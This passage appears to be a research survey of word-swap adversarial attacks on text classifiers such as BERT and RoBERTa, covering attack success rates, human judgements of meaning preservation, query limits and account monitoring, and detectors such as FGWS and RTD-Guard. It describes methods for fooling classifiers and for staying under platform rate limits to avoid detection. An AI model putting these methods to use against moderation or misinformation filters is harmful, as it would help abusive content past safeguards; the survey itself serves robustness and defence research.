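| Attack | AG News: success rate | AG News: one-word share of successes | MR: success rate | MR: one-word share of successes |
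|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 17.0% | 72.4% | 49.2% |
| BAE | 19.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 66.6% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% | 66.2% |

TextFooler succeeded by changing a single word in about 36% of the MR sentences it attacked (0.724 × 0.492), but in only about 11% of the AG News texts.

The same word can also change how a model classifies many different texts. BERT repeatedly classified business news as technology news when "online" was inserted. To measure this effect, Xu and colleagues substituted every word in BERT's vocabulary into every position of a large set of sentences. On AG News, 95% of the words could each change the answer for at least 6.5% of the texts, and the top 0.1% could each do so for at least 38.7%. The corresponding figures for MR were 12.4% and 49.4%.

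These figures are not counts of adversarial examples, because the test doesn't check whether a swap changes the text's meaning. If "terrible" replaces "wonderful" in a review, the model should change its answer. Xu and colleagues therefore built a separate attack, SP-Attack, which tries the 50 most effective words and selects for similarity and natural wording. It changes one word per text and succeeded on 82.7% of AG News texts and 93.5% of MR sentences. Human judges thought that 87% of the altered AG News texts and 93% of the altered MR sentences kept their original label, compared with 80% and 69% for TextFooler, so changing fewer words seems to help preserve the label.

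### What gradient access adds

An attacker who has the model's parameters can estimate the effect of many swaps without testing each one. Let e(w) be the embedding of the original word, e(w′) that of its replacement, and g the gradient of the log probability of the correct label with respect to e(w). Then log F_y(x′) ≈ log F_y(x) + g · (e(w′) − e(w)). If g is (2, −1) and the embedding changes by (−0.3, 0.2), the estimated change is −0.6 − 0.2 = −0.8, which would lower a probability of 0.90 to about 0.40. The attacker can rank the possible swaps by this estimate and test only the most promising. HotFlip uses gradients this way to choose which character to change, and A2T uses them to generate word swaps quickly enough for training. When Xu and colleagues trained BERT with A2T, SP-Attack's success rate on MR fell from 93.5% to 69.3%. Their own training method, which uses the gradient estimate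 to find harmful one-word swaps, lowered it to 61.8%.

### Which assumptions fit a deployed system

Hiding a model's scores blocks attacks such as TextFooler in their original form, but an attacker can use a label-only attack instead. Limiting queries hinders attackers more. HQA-Attack succeeded on 73.9% of Yelp reviews with up to 1,000 queries, but on only 34.4% with up to 100. These figures come from two studies with different victim models and rules, so the query limit may explain only part of the difference.

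The pattern of queries can also reveal an attack. An operator can compare each new text with recent ones from the same account and block the account when too many are nearly identical. According to Enhos and colleagues, an account that makes many queries often attracts suspicion even without such a comparison.

This kind of monitoring works best against attacks that search by querying the victim model. Attacks that use prepared dictionaries still submit a run of about 30 similar texts, but SEP-Attack submits only ten and TDOA as few as one. TDOA's first 50 submissions are different texts, so they could pass for normal use. Enhos and colleagues warn that attackers could prepare dictionaries for a particular platform to stay below its rate limits and avoid this kind of detection.

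The most realistic assumption about an attacker depends on what the product reveals and what happens after a failed attempt. A company that sells text classification expects customers to send thousands of texts, so an attacker can run a long search. On a social media platform, repeated violations may lead to a ban, so an attacker has a few attempts at most, which is closer to the single attempt that Na and colleagues assume. Someone inside the company may have the model itself. Xu and colleagues describe an insider who uses gradients to find the most effective words and passes the list to others, who need very few queries.

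## What remains when the meaning must be preserved

A word-swap attack exposes a model's error only if the swap leaves the correct answer unchanged. TextFooler and the genetic attack check this with automatic filters, and small user studies in the original papers gave mostly favourable results. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues had independent judges read the altered texts, then tightened TextFooler's filters until the judges generally agreed that the swaps preserved the meaning. On MR, a dataset of film-review sentences, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6%.

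### Testing the constraints

Word-swap attacks aim to meet all four constraints that Morris and colleagues define: an altered text should keep its meaning, contain no new grammar errors, overlap closely with the original and not look altered. A program can measure overlap by counting changed characters, so their study tested the other three. It used texts that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT and others that the genetic attack had altered to fool an LSTM.

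| Constraint | Test | TextFooler | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Average agreement that the changes preserve it (1 to 5) | 3.28 | 2.70 |
| Grammar | Share of texts with more errors than the original | 50% | 32% |
| Not looking altered | Judges' accuracy at telling altered from real texts (chance is 50%) | 69.2% | not tested |

For the first test, ten crowdworkers saw both versions of each text side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning." Morris and colleagues set 4, "Agree", as the lowest acceptable average. Neither attack reached it, and TextFooler's average was close to "Not sure". On a typical text, only about five of the ten crowdworkers chose the most common answer.

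The genetic attack's lower rating is surprising, because it accepts only fairly close embedding neighbours. Morris and colleagues suggest that TextFooler benefits from its sentence-similarity check. In the original experiments, the genetic attack also changed more than twice the share of words in IMDB reviews that TextFooler did, which may have lowered its rating.

### How the question affects the answer

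In Jin and colleagues' own user study of TextFooler, the similarity score on MR was 0.91 out of 1. Morris and colleagues' judges gave TextFooler's MR sentences 3.37 out of 5, or about 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two studies used different judges and victim models, and they also asked different questions. Jin and colleagues asked whether the original and altered sentences were similar.

TextFooler changed a description of a film from "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". It left the rest of the sentence, which names the people who made the film, unchanged. A judge could reasonably call the two versions similar because they share most of their words, but a judge who is asked whether the changes preserve the meaning has to compare "riveting" with "baffling". Morris and colleagues warn that Amazon Mechanical Turk's ready-made questionnaire,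 which runs from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar", favours word-swap attacks.

People can misunderstand the more direct question too. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked workers whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning. In a trial run, many agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves it. The researchers then added a note that the question was about meaning, not about whether both words fit the same context.

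Another solution is to ask about meaning and style separately. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), linguists compared two altered versions of each text and chose which kept the meaning better and which sounded more authentic. In an example from their instructions, replacing "destroy" with "save" may sound more natural than replacing it with "knock", but it reverses the meaning.

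### Grammar errors and suspicious readers

Morris and colleagues counted grammar errors with LanguageTool, a rule-based checker. Many of the errors the attacks introduced were ones that people rarely make. Across 3,115 texts from the two attacks, cases of "a" before a plural rose from 20 to 294, as in "a grates, lanky flick". Wrong verb forms after words such as "can't" rose from 25 to 328, as in "i can't compares". Both errors are likely when an attack treats other forms of a word as synonyms.

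Longer texts had more errors, since they give an attack more chances to make one. TextFooler added errors to 61% of the Yelp reviews and 53% of the IMDB reviews, but only 28% of the MR sentences.

To find out whether the alterations were noticeable, Morris and colleagues mixed real and altered MR sentences and asked workers to identify which were real and which were altered. The workers gave 1,000 answers about each kind.

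| Sentence | Judged real | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 814 | 186 |
| Altered by TextFooler | 430 | 570 |

Of the 2,000 answers, 1,384 (69.2%) were correct. The judges mistook 43% of the altered sentences for real ones, even though they knew that a computer had altered some of the texts. Ordinary readers have no such warning and would probably miss more.

### TextFooler with stricter rules

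Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler, TFAdjusted, uses the same search but raises the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9. It also requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.98 and rejects any text in which LanguageTool finds new errors. They chose the sentence limit by having people rate 100 altered texts at each of five settings from 0.95 to 0.99. At 0.98, the judges agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. TFAdjusted measures sentence similarity using a version of BERT trained for that purpose instead of TextFooler's encoder, so the two attacks' sentence limits are not directly comparable.

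The table shows the results against BERT. Human judges rated only the first three datasets.

| Dataset | Meaning, TextFooler | Meaning, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The judges' accuracy at spotting altered MR sentences also fell, from 69.2% to 58.8%. By definition, LanguageTool found no new errors in the texts, but Chiang and Lee's test showed that it misses many.

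TextFooler's success rates on the first three datasets match those calculated from Jin and colleagues' published accuracies, so Morris and colleagues probably used those accuracies. Their own run on MR, described below, gave a success rate of 91.1%. The fall is about 80 percentage points using that figure and 76 using the published one.

Morris and colleagues also list ten randomly chosen attempts on MR. TextFooler succeeded in nine of them and TFAdjusted in one. Most of the nine contain obvious faults. For instance, "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals", and a story "powerful enough" to hold the viewer's attention became "pompous enough". A few are less clearly faulty, such as the change from a "passable date film" to a "presentable" one.

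In the one attempt where both attacks succeeded, TextFooler changed a film's "clever bits" to "clever smithereens" and TFAdjusted changed them to "clever traits". BERT had classified the original sentence with only 61% confidence, compared with at least 84% for the other nine, so a small change was enough to alter its answer. But some of the remaining successes reveal genuine weaknesses. In "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", TFAdjusted changed "film" to "films", which switched BERT's answer from negative to positive.

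Most of the fall in success comes from the word limit, as the earlier results for MR, IMDB and SNLI show. On Yelp, removing this limit raises the success rate from 5.3% to 74.6%, while removing the sentence limit raises it only to 22.9% and removing the grammar check only to 5.8%. The grammar check hardly hinders the attack, presumably because the attack can usually find another candidate in the right form.

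Stricter rules also leave fewer altered texts to train on. From the 9,595 sentences in the MR training set, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted only 825. Adding TextFooler's texts to the training data lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary sentences, while adding TFAdjusted's raised it slightly. Over five training runs, neither set made the model significantly more robust on average. Jin and colleagues had reported a modest improvement in robustness from training on TextFooler's texts. Robustness varied widely between runs, and Morris and colleagues suspect that Jin and colleagues trained only one model on each set and happened to get a more robust one.

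### The two searches under equal constraints

Morris and colleagues tested whether a better search explains TextFooler's higher published success rates. They ran the greedy and genetic searches against BERT on 1,000 MR sentences, using the same candidates and constraints for both.

| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Greedy | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
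| TextFooler | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted | Greedy | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| TFAdjusted | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search succeeds slightly more often under both sets of constraints. Morris and colleagues therefore attribute TextFooler's lead in the published figures to its looser constraints. Changing the constraints shifts the success rate by more than 80 percentage points, compared with less than four for changing the search method.

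The wider benchmark in *Searching for a Search Method* supports this result. The genetic search had a higher success rate than TextFooler's ranking method in 14 of the 15 combinations of model, dataset and candidate source. The exception was BERT on Yelp reviews with sememe-based candidates, where the genetic search succeeded 89.3% of the time and TextFooler's method 91.9%.

This advantage requires many queries. The genetic search used about 42 times as many as the greedy search under TextFooler's rules and more than 160 times as many under TFAdjusted's. When the benchmark limited queries on Yelp and MR, the ranking methods soon reached fairly high success rates and the genetic search lagged behind. An attacker who can submit only 100 texts would do better with TextFooler's search.

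The search method can also affect how closely the altered text resembles the original. The benchmark compared texts on which every search had succeeded. For BERT on Yelp with embedding neighbours, TextFooler's ranking changed 6.9% of the words, while a greedy search that compares all positions at every step changed 3.4%. The more thorough search also produced more natural wording. It raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, by 22%, compared with 47% for TextFooler's ranking.

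### Judging one swap at a time

Hauser and colleagues studied four attacks on BERT and had people judge individual word swaps instead of whole texts. For each attack, ten workers rated 100 word pairs without context and another 100 inside a short passage. The scale ran from 1 to 7, with 5 meaning "Somewhat Agree" that the change preserves the meaning.

An attack usually makes several swaps, so the researchers estimated how often all of them would be acceptable. If q is the share of acceptable swaps and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words, then

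share of valid attacks ≈ Σᵢ p(i) × qⁱ

For TextFooler, 24% of the swaps shown in context received an average rating above 5. If each swap independently has a 24% chance of being valid, an altered text with two swaps has about a 6% chance of being valid, and one with three swaps has about a 1% chance.

| Attack | Average rating in context | Swaps rated above 5 | Estimated share of valid attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
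| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

PWWS did about as well as TextFooler when workers saw only the two words (3.83 and 3.88), but much worse when they saw the words in context. This fits Chiang and Lee's finding that most of the WordNet synonyms PWWS uses belong to the wrong sense of the word.

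Hauser and colleagues conclude that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks do not preserve meaning. Their formula treats the swaps in a text as independent, which they acknowledge they are not. They argue that it still overestimates the share of valid attacks, partly because people are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes. But good and bad swaps may cluster in different texts, which would make the true share higher. Suppose the probability that a swap is valid is 0.48 in half of the texts and 0 in the rest, so the average is still 0.24. Then 0.5 × 0.48², or about 12%, of the texts with two swaps would be valid, which is twice the share given by the formula.

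The same study measured how much TextFooler gains from comparing each new version of the text with the previous one instead of the original. The first row of the table shows the attack as published, and the other rows show it when every comparison is with the original text.

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Success, AG News | Success, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.88, compared with previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
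| 0.50 | 0.88 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

Preventing this drift without raising either limit removes most of the attack's successes on AG News and almost half on Yelp. Hauser and colleagues consider Morris and colleagues' limits of 0.9 and 0.98 too strict, because judges also accepted some swaps with lower similarity. The strict limits reject those acceptable swaps along with the bad ones, so TFAdjusted's success rate could underestimate how often a careful attacker would succeed.

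Hauser and colleagues also made BERT harder to attack by adding texts to its training data in which words were replaced with randomly chosen embedding neighbours. This lowered the published TextFooler's success rate to 52.4% on AG News and 29.8% on Yelp. They infer that many of the attack's successes come from giving the model kinds of text that were absent from its training data.

### People as attackers

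The programs may succeed so rarely under strict rules because good adversarial examples are rare, or because the programs are bad at finding them. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, tested this by giving the job to 43 crowdworkers instead. Each worker altered four IMDB reviews to fool a RoBERTa classifier, and 170 reviews were usable after technical errors.

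The workers could only replace single words, with instructions to preserve the meaning and grammar. After each change, they saw the model's new confidence, with the words that influenced it most highlighted. They had to submit at least 15 rounds of changes per review, and the task took almost two hours on average.

Four programs attacked the same reviews. Other people then rated the sentiment of each result without seeing the original. The third column gives the share of successful texts whose rated sentiment matched the original. The query counts are averages for those texts. The genetic attack is the faster version by Jia and colleagues.

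| Attacker | Success rate | Sentiment kept | Texts with added grammar errors | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 34.7% | 11 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 37.1% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 92.4% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 56.5% | 515 |
| Sememes and particle swarm | 100% | 82% | 22.4% | 140,956 |

People did not find better adversarial examples than the programs. Their altered reviews often changed the sentiment, even though the instructions forbade it, and mostly sounded no more natural than the programs' reviews. When the crowdworkers practised without having to preserve meaning or grammar, their success rate was 86%. Under the strict instructions, researchers with experience in language processing had an even lower success rate than the crowdworkers, so swapping single words without changing the meaning is evidently hard even for experts.

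People needed far fewer queries than the programs, but this count leaves out the queries used to work out which words to highlight. It would also be impractical to ask a person to try thousands of versions.

Multiplying TextFooler's first two figures suggests that it fooled the model and kept the sentiment in about 92% of the reviews. This figure is approximate because the researchers left out texts that the raters placed exactly between positive and negative, but it is far above Hauser and colleagues' estimate that 4% of TextFooler's successes are valid.

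Hauser and colleagues required every swap to preserve the meaning, while Mozes and colleagues required only that the review as a whole keep its sentiment. In one review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies". This reverses the meaning of the phrase, but the raters still gave the whole review the most negative score, presumably because of the rest of the text. RoBERTa misclassified it as positive. The altered review is therefore an adversarial example for sentiment, although it would fail a test that checks each swap's meaning.

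### A survey of 378 readers

In the largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) used nine word-based attacks to fool DistilBERT classifiers on IMDB, MR and Yelp. They then showed 378 people a selection of the resulting texts, each at most 50 words long.

Each participant first read five altered and five original texts in random order, without seeing two versions of the same text. They labelled the sentiment of each and judged whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they compared four altered texts with the originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well each kept the original meaning. The table gives the results for six of the attacks, again using the faster version of the genetic attack.

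| Texts | Correct label | Judged computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| Sememes and particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

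Overall, people gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered texts, compared with 88.78% of the unaltered ones, but the results varied widely between attacks. People did not do significantly worse on texts altered by TextFooler or the genetic attack than on the originals, so most of these two attacks' successes on sentiment are real model errors. On texts altered by BAE or CLARE, which both take their replacements from a masked language model, people did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

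In Mozes and colleagues' study, BAE kept the sentiment in 82% of its successful adversarial texts. The figure here is much lower, probably partly because the texts are shorter.

Readers noticed alterations more often than they were misled by them. They judged 60% of the altered texts to be computer-generated and, in those texts, identified 45% of the changed words. Changing more words made readers more suspicious but did not affect whether they chose the correct label. The survey used roughly equal numbers of texts at each level of change, up to 40% of the words. TextFooler usually changes far less than 40%, so its typical texts may be less conspicuous than these figures suggest.

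Dyrmishi and colleagues also report that readers found texts with grammar errors less suspicious, but this may be a mistake in the analysis. The questionnaire asked whether a text "respects" the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors, but the researchers appear to have counted "yes" as meaning that it had some. If this is corrected, readers would have judged 73% of the ungrammatical texts and 45% of the grammatical ones to be computer-altered. The mistake would also explain why CLARE's texts seemed to have the most errors when readers saw them alone, but the fewest new errors when readers compared them with the originals.

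### Texts that make factual claims

One bad word swap may change the meaning of a factual claim, even though a review can keep its overall meaning after a similar mistake. In 2024, the CheckThat! Lab, a shared task in which research teams compete on the same problem, asked teams to fool misinformation detectors without changing what the texts meant. Human assessors then labelled samples of the altered texts as preserving the meaning, changing it or making no sense.

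*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* reports that only 7% of the altered texts its team assessed kept their original meaning, while 63% changed meaning and 30% made no sense. The paper attributes many of the changed meanings to replacement words from a masked language model, and much of the nonsense to deleted words. All the texts came from one dataset, and 96% came from attacks on a model specially trained to resist them, so the attacks may have needed more drastic changes than usual.

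*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reports a similar result from another team. Assessors found that 11% of the team's texts preserved the meaning, although an automatic similarity score had been much more favourable. Changing one sentence can change the claim a text makes while leaving most of its content intact. The score gives such a text partial credit, whereas the assessors judged the whole text.

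Recent studies also use language models as judges, which is cheaper than asking people. *LBA* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label MR sentences that five label-only attacks had altered to fool BERT. GPT-4o's labels matched the originals for 61% to 66% of the altered sentences, depending on the attack, compared with 91.5% of unaltered ones. This suggests that many of the alterations changed the sentiment. But GPT-4o may also have mislabelled some sentences that a person would still label correctly, so its labels cannot establish whether the meaning was preserved.

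### Attackers who don't need natural text

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that an attack on a system with human readers fails if its text is invalid or unnatural. A hateful message has no effect if readers no longer find it hateful, and a phishing email with strange vocabulary may make its target suspicious.

In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) dispute the need for natural text. They argue that security research should start from what real attackers want. Someone who posts abuse wants to get an offensive message past a filter and have people understand it, and so has no reason to hide the alterations from those people. They add that such attackers see only whether the filter accepts or rejects a post, and that many published attacks need too many queries and too much time to be practical.

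Chen and colleagues therefore collected datasets for five security tasks into a benchmark called Advbench and built a simple attack from handwritten rules. They report that the attack has more practical value than earlier methods.

By this argument, the attacker's text can be ungrammatical and conspicuous, but it must still convey the intended message. An abusive post that reads "a grates, lanky flick" would still work if readers understood the insult, but one that changed "riveting" to "baffling" would no longer say what its author meant.

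The relevant success rate therefore depends on the attacker's aim. A spammer who needs only to be understood could use many of the TextFooler texts that readers found suspicious but still labelled correctly. The lower rates under strict rules are more relevant to the plagiarist in Morris and colleagues' example, who needs natural wording too. Researchers testing whether a model treats synonyms alike also need strict rules about meaning.

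## Detecting altered texts by program

An operator can also screen the texts that reach a classifier and set aside any that seem altered. Human readers notice many alterations, but they can't check every text a large service receives. A program has to rely on traces that the attack leaves in the text, or on how the victim model's output changes when the program alters the text again.

### The traces each attack leaves

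Word-swap attacks tend to replace common words with rare ones. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) counted how often the original words and their replacements occur in a RoBERTa classifier's training data. The table gives typical counts, converted from the published average logarithms.

| Attack | IMDB: original words | IMDB: replacements | SST-2: original words | SST-2: replacements |
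|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 665 | 40 | 81 | 7 |
| PWWS | 990 | 81 | 122 | 18 |
| Random WordNet synonyms | 2,000 | 30 | 221 | 8 |

Random synonyms show the widest gap, so the trace comes mainly from the candidate lists rather than the search. A common word such as "good" has many synonyms, most of them rarer. Some replacements never occur in the training data. Without these, the genetic attack's replacements still occur only about 55 times on IMDB, but the gap on SST-2 narrows to 81 against 37.

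AddAny leaves a different trace, because a language model should find its ungrammatical word sequences hard to predict. Perplexity measures this difficulty:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability the language model gave to word i. A perplexity of 30 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words.

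A short burst of nonsense can be hard to detect from the perplexity of a long passage as a whole. In an invented example, if a 120-word passage has a perplexity of 30 and ten added words have a perplexity of 5,000, the whole text has a perplexity of only about 44, which is unremarkable. A program that scored each sentence separately would find the added words easily.

A grammatical AddSent sentence leaves few surface traces, since it reads normally and need not contain rare words. It repeats much of the question, but so do many original sentences in SQuAD.

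### Frequency-guided word substitution

Mozes and colleagues built a detector, FGWS, that reverses the swap from common to rare words. It works as follows:

1. It finds every word that occurs less often in the training data than a set limit.
2. For each of these words, it collects the WordNet synonyms and the nearest GloVe neighbours, and picks the most frequent one. It makes the replacement only if the new word is more common than the old one.
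3. It submits both versions to the classifier. If y is the label of the text as received, X, and X′ is the version with common words, it flags the text when f_y(X) − f_y(X′) > γ, where f_y is the probability of label y and γ is a threshold.

The numbers in this example are invented. A classifier receives "A winsome film with a canny script" and rates it as negative with a probability of 0.62. "Winsome" occurs 6 times and "canny" 4 times, both below the limit of 20, so FGWS replaces them with "charming" (850 occurrences) and "clever" (620). The classifier gives "A charming film with a clever script" a 0.03 probability of being negative. The difference of 0.59 is above the threshold of 0.10, so FGWS flags the text.

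An honest reviewer can also use rare words. Suppose the classifier rates "A droll film with a clever script" as positive with probability 0.97. FGWS changes "droll" to "funny", and the probability rises to 0.98. The difference is −0.01, so FGWS does not flag the text.

FGWS needs score access to the classifier, two queries per text and word counts from the training data. To choose the limit on word frequency, Mozes and colleagues also used texts altered by a simple synonym attack, not by the attacks they wanted to detect. They set γ so that FGWS would flag at most 10% of unaltered validation texts. The table gives the results for RoBERTa. The detection rate is the share of successful adversarial examples that the program flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered texts that it flags.

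| Dataset | Genetic attack detected | PWWS detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 81.5% | 76.4% | 9.3% |
| SST-2 | 57.0% | 65.6% | 11.4% |

FGWS catches fewer altered texts when fewer false alarms are allowed. With γ set for a false-alarm rate of 1% or 5%, it caught between 33.6% and 90.0% of the altered texts on IMDB and between 31.7% and 67.2% on SST-2, depending on the attack and the setting.

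The published mistakes of FGWS include both false alarms and a missed attack. Names are often rare, so FGWS turned "tony hawk", a skateboarder's name in an unaltered SST-2 sentence, into "kevin pitch". It also changed several other words in the sentence, which flipped the label and caused a false alarm. In another unaltered review, it replaced "wholeheartedly" with "disagree" in front of "recommend". It missed an IMDB review in which the genetic attack had changed "the same old killings" to "the same ancient killings". "Ancient" occurs about 160 times in the training data, too often to count as rare, so FGWS changed nothing.

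The version with common words can also serve as a repaired text. Classifying it instead of the received text raised RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB texts altered by the genetic attack from 47.7% to 80.6%. On unaltered texts, the same replacement lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on IMDB and 1.8 on SST-2.

*Lexicon-Based Random Substitute and Word-Variant Voting Models for Detecting Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) combined FGWS with two other substitution defences, one that swaps in random synonyms and one that swaps in random words from a list built from the dataset. On IMDB and Yelp reviews altered by PWWS, TextFooler and BAE, the combination reached an F1 of 86.3%, compared with 76.8% for the random-synonym method alone. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of alarms that are real.

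### RTD-Guard

Rarity is an indirect clue, since how common a word is doesn't determine whether it fits its context. In *RTD-Guard*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) look for misplaced words directly, using a part of the pretrained model ELECTRA called the discriminator. During ELECTRA's training, a second model fills about 15% of the positions in a text with plausible guesses, and the discriminator learns to tell whether each word or piece of a word is original or replaced. Word-swap attacks also insert plausible replacements, so Zhu and colleagues use the discriminator without further training.

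RTD-Guard masks the five pieces that the discriminator considers most likely to be replacements. It then compares the victim model's confidence before and after:

S = (f_c(x) − f_c(xᵐ))²

Here x is the text as received, c is its label, and xᵐ is its masked version. The standard threshold for S is 0.09, which corresponds to a change in confidence of 0.3.

In one published example, the classifier labelled a news item about an e-mail scam as Sci/Tech with 97% confidence. An attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", which changed the label to World with 54% confidence. The discriminator picked out "hoax", "battalion" and part of "leiter", along with an unaltered word, "chief", earlier in the text. After masking, the classifier returned to Sci/Tech with 96% confidence. Its confidence in World was therefore at most 4%, so S is at least (0.54 − 0.04)², or 0.25, and RTD-Guard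 flags the text.

The program can restore the correct label without finding every swap. In a sports item with about a dozen altered words, masking a few of them restored the correct label with 98% confidence.

Masking the words that look most out of place in an unaltered text usually changes the classifier's confidence much less. These words tend to be names or connecting words, and the topic or sentiment rarely depends on them. Zhu and colleagues contrast this with GradMask, an earlier detector that uses gradients to find and mask the words that matter most to the classifier. In an unaltered review, these are often the adjectives that express the reviewer's opinion, so masking several of them can change the label and cause a false alarm.

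RTD-Guard needs access to the classifier's scores and two queries per text. It needs no altered texts for training, though Zhu and colleagues chose the threshold on a validation set. They tested it on the benchmark from *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022), which contains texts altered by TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TFAdjusted, the strict version of TextFooler. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, RTD-Guard detected 96.3% to 100% of the successful attacks on a BERT classifier, depending on the attack and the dataset (AG News, IMDB or Yelp).

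RTD-Guard processed 2,444 news items in 35 seconds on one graphics card, or about 14 milliseconds each. Half of that time was spent running the classifier twice on each item. FGWS took 78 seconds, and WDR, a detector that deletes each word in turn and records the change in confidence, took 384 seconds. Using a smaller discriminator, with 14 million parameters instead of 335 million, cut RTD-Guard's time to 29 seconds and still caught at least 90.9% of the altered texts in every test. RTD-Guard needs a discriminator trained on the same language as the texts.

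### Guided perturbation sensitivity

An operator who runs the classifier can also inspect its internal representation of a text. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026) measures how much this representation, a list of numbers averaged over the network's last layer, changes when one word is removed.

GPS first uses gradients to rank the words by their influence on the classifier's answer. It masks the top 20 words one at a time and calculates the shift for each:

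s = 1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between the representations of the full and the masked text. A small neural network then reads the shifts and the influence scores in the order of the words and decides whether the text is altered.

When Tuck and Verma masked influential words, the average shift was 0.028 for altered texts and 0.014 for unaltered ones. When they masked random words, it was 0.026 and 0.013. An altered text therefore seems to be unstable as a whole, not only at the swapped words. Ranking words by influence still makes the neural network more accurate. With RoBERTa on AG News, GPS classified 88.7% of the TextFooler test texts correctly when it masked influential words and 77.5% when it masked random ones.

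Tuck and Verma tested GPS on IMDB, AG News and Yelp, with RoBERTa and DeBERTa as the victim models. They used three attacks, including DeepWordBug, which misspells words instead of swapping them.

| Attack | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 91.9% |
| BERT-Attack | 75.5% | 87.0% |
| DeepWordBug | 89.5% | 96.8% |

The paper's headline accuracy of over 85% holds for the average over all 18 combinations, which is 88.5%, but not for five of the six results for BERT-Attack. A detector that measures how sharply the model's error rises around a text did better than GPS against BERT-Attack on IMDB and Yelp.

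Tuck and Verma don't report false alarms separately, though an operator would need to know the rate. If half of the test texts were altered, as in the training set, 90% accuracy could mean 90% detection with 10% false alarms, or 98% detection with 18% false alarms.

GPS has more requirements than the other two detectors. It needs gradient access, and it needs labelled examples of altered and unaltered texts to train the neural network, 5,000 for each combination in the main tests. Once trained, it works well on a new dataset but less reliably on a new attack. After training on Yelp, its F1 was 0.883 on Yelp and 0.878 on IMDB. A version trained on DeepWordBug scored 0.943 on that attack and 0.649 on BERT-Attack, so training on misspellings did little to help it detect word swaps.

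The amount of computation grows with the number of masked words, because each one requires another pass through the model. Masking five words instead of 50 kept more than 98% of the performance.

### Whether stricter attacks are harder to catch

Attacks that preserve meaning better might be harder to detect. The benchmark by Yoo and colleagues can be used to test this because it includes both TextFooler and TFAdjusted. The table averages Zhu and colleagues' published detection rates over AG News, IMDB and Yelp, at a 10% false-alarm rate. RDE, Yoo and colleagues' own detector, estimates where the model's internal representations of ordinary training texts lie and flags texts whose representations fall outside those regions, so it needs access to the model's internals.

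| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 51% | 46% | 22% | 23% |
| FGWS | 84% | 89% | 63% | 72% |
| RDE | 96% | 87% | 91% | 94% |
| GradMask | 97% | 92% | 93% | 98% |
| RTD-Guard | 98% | 98% | 98% | 99% |

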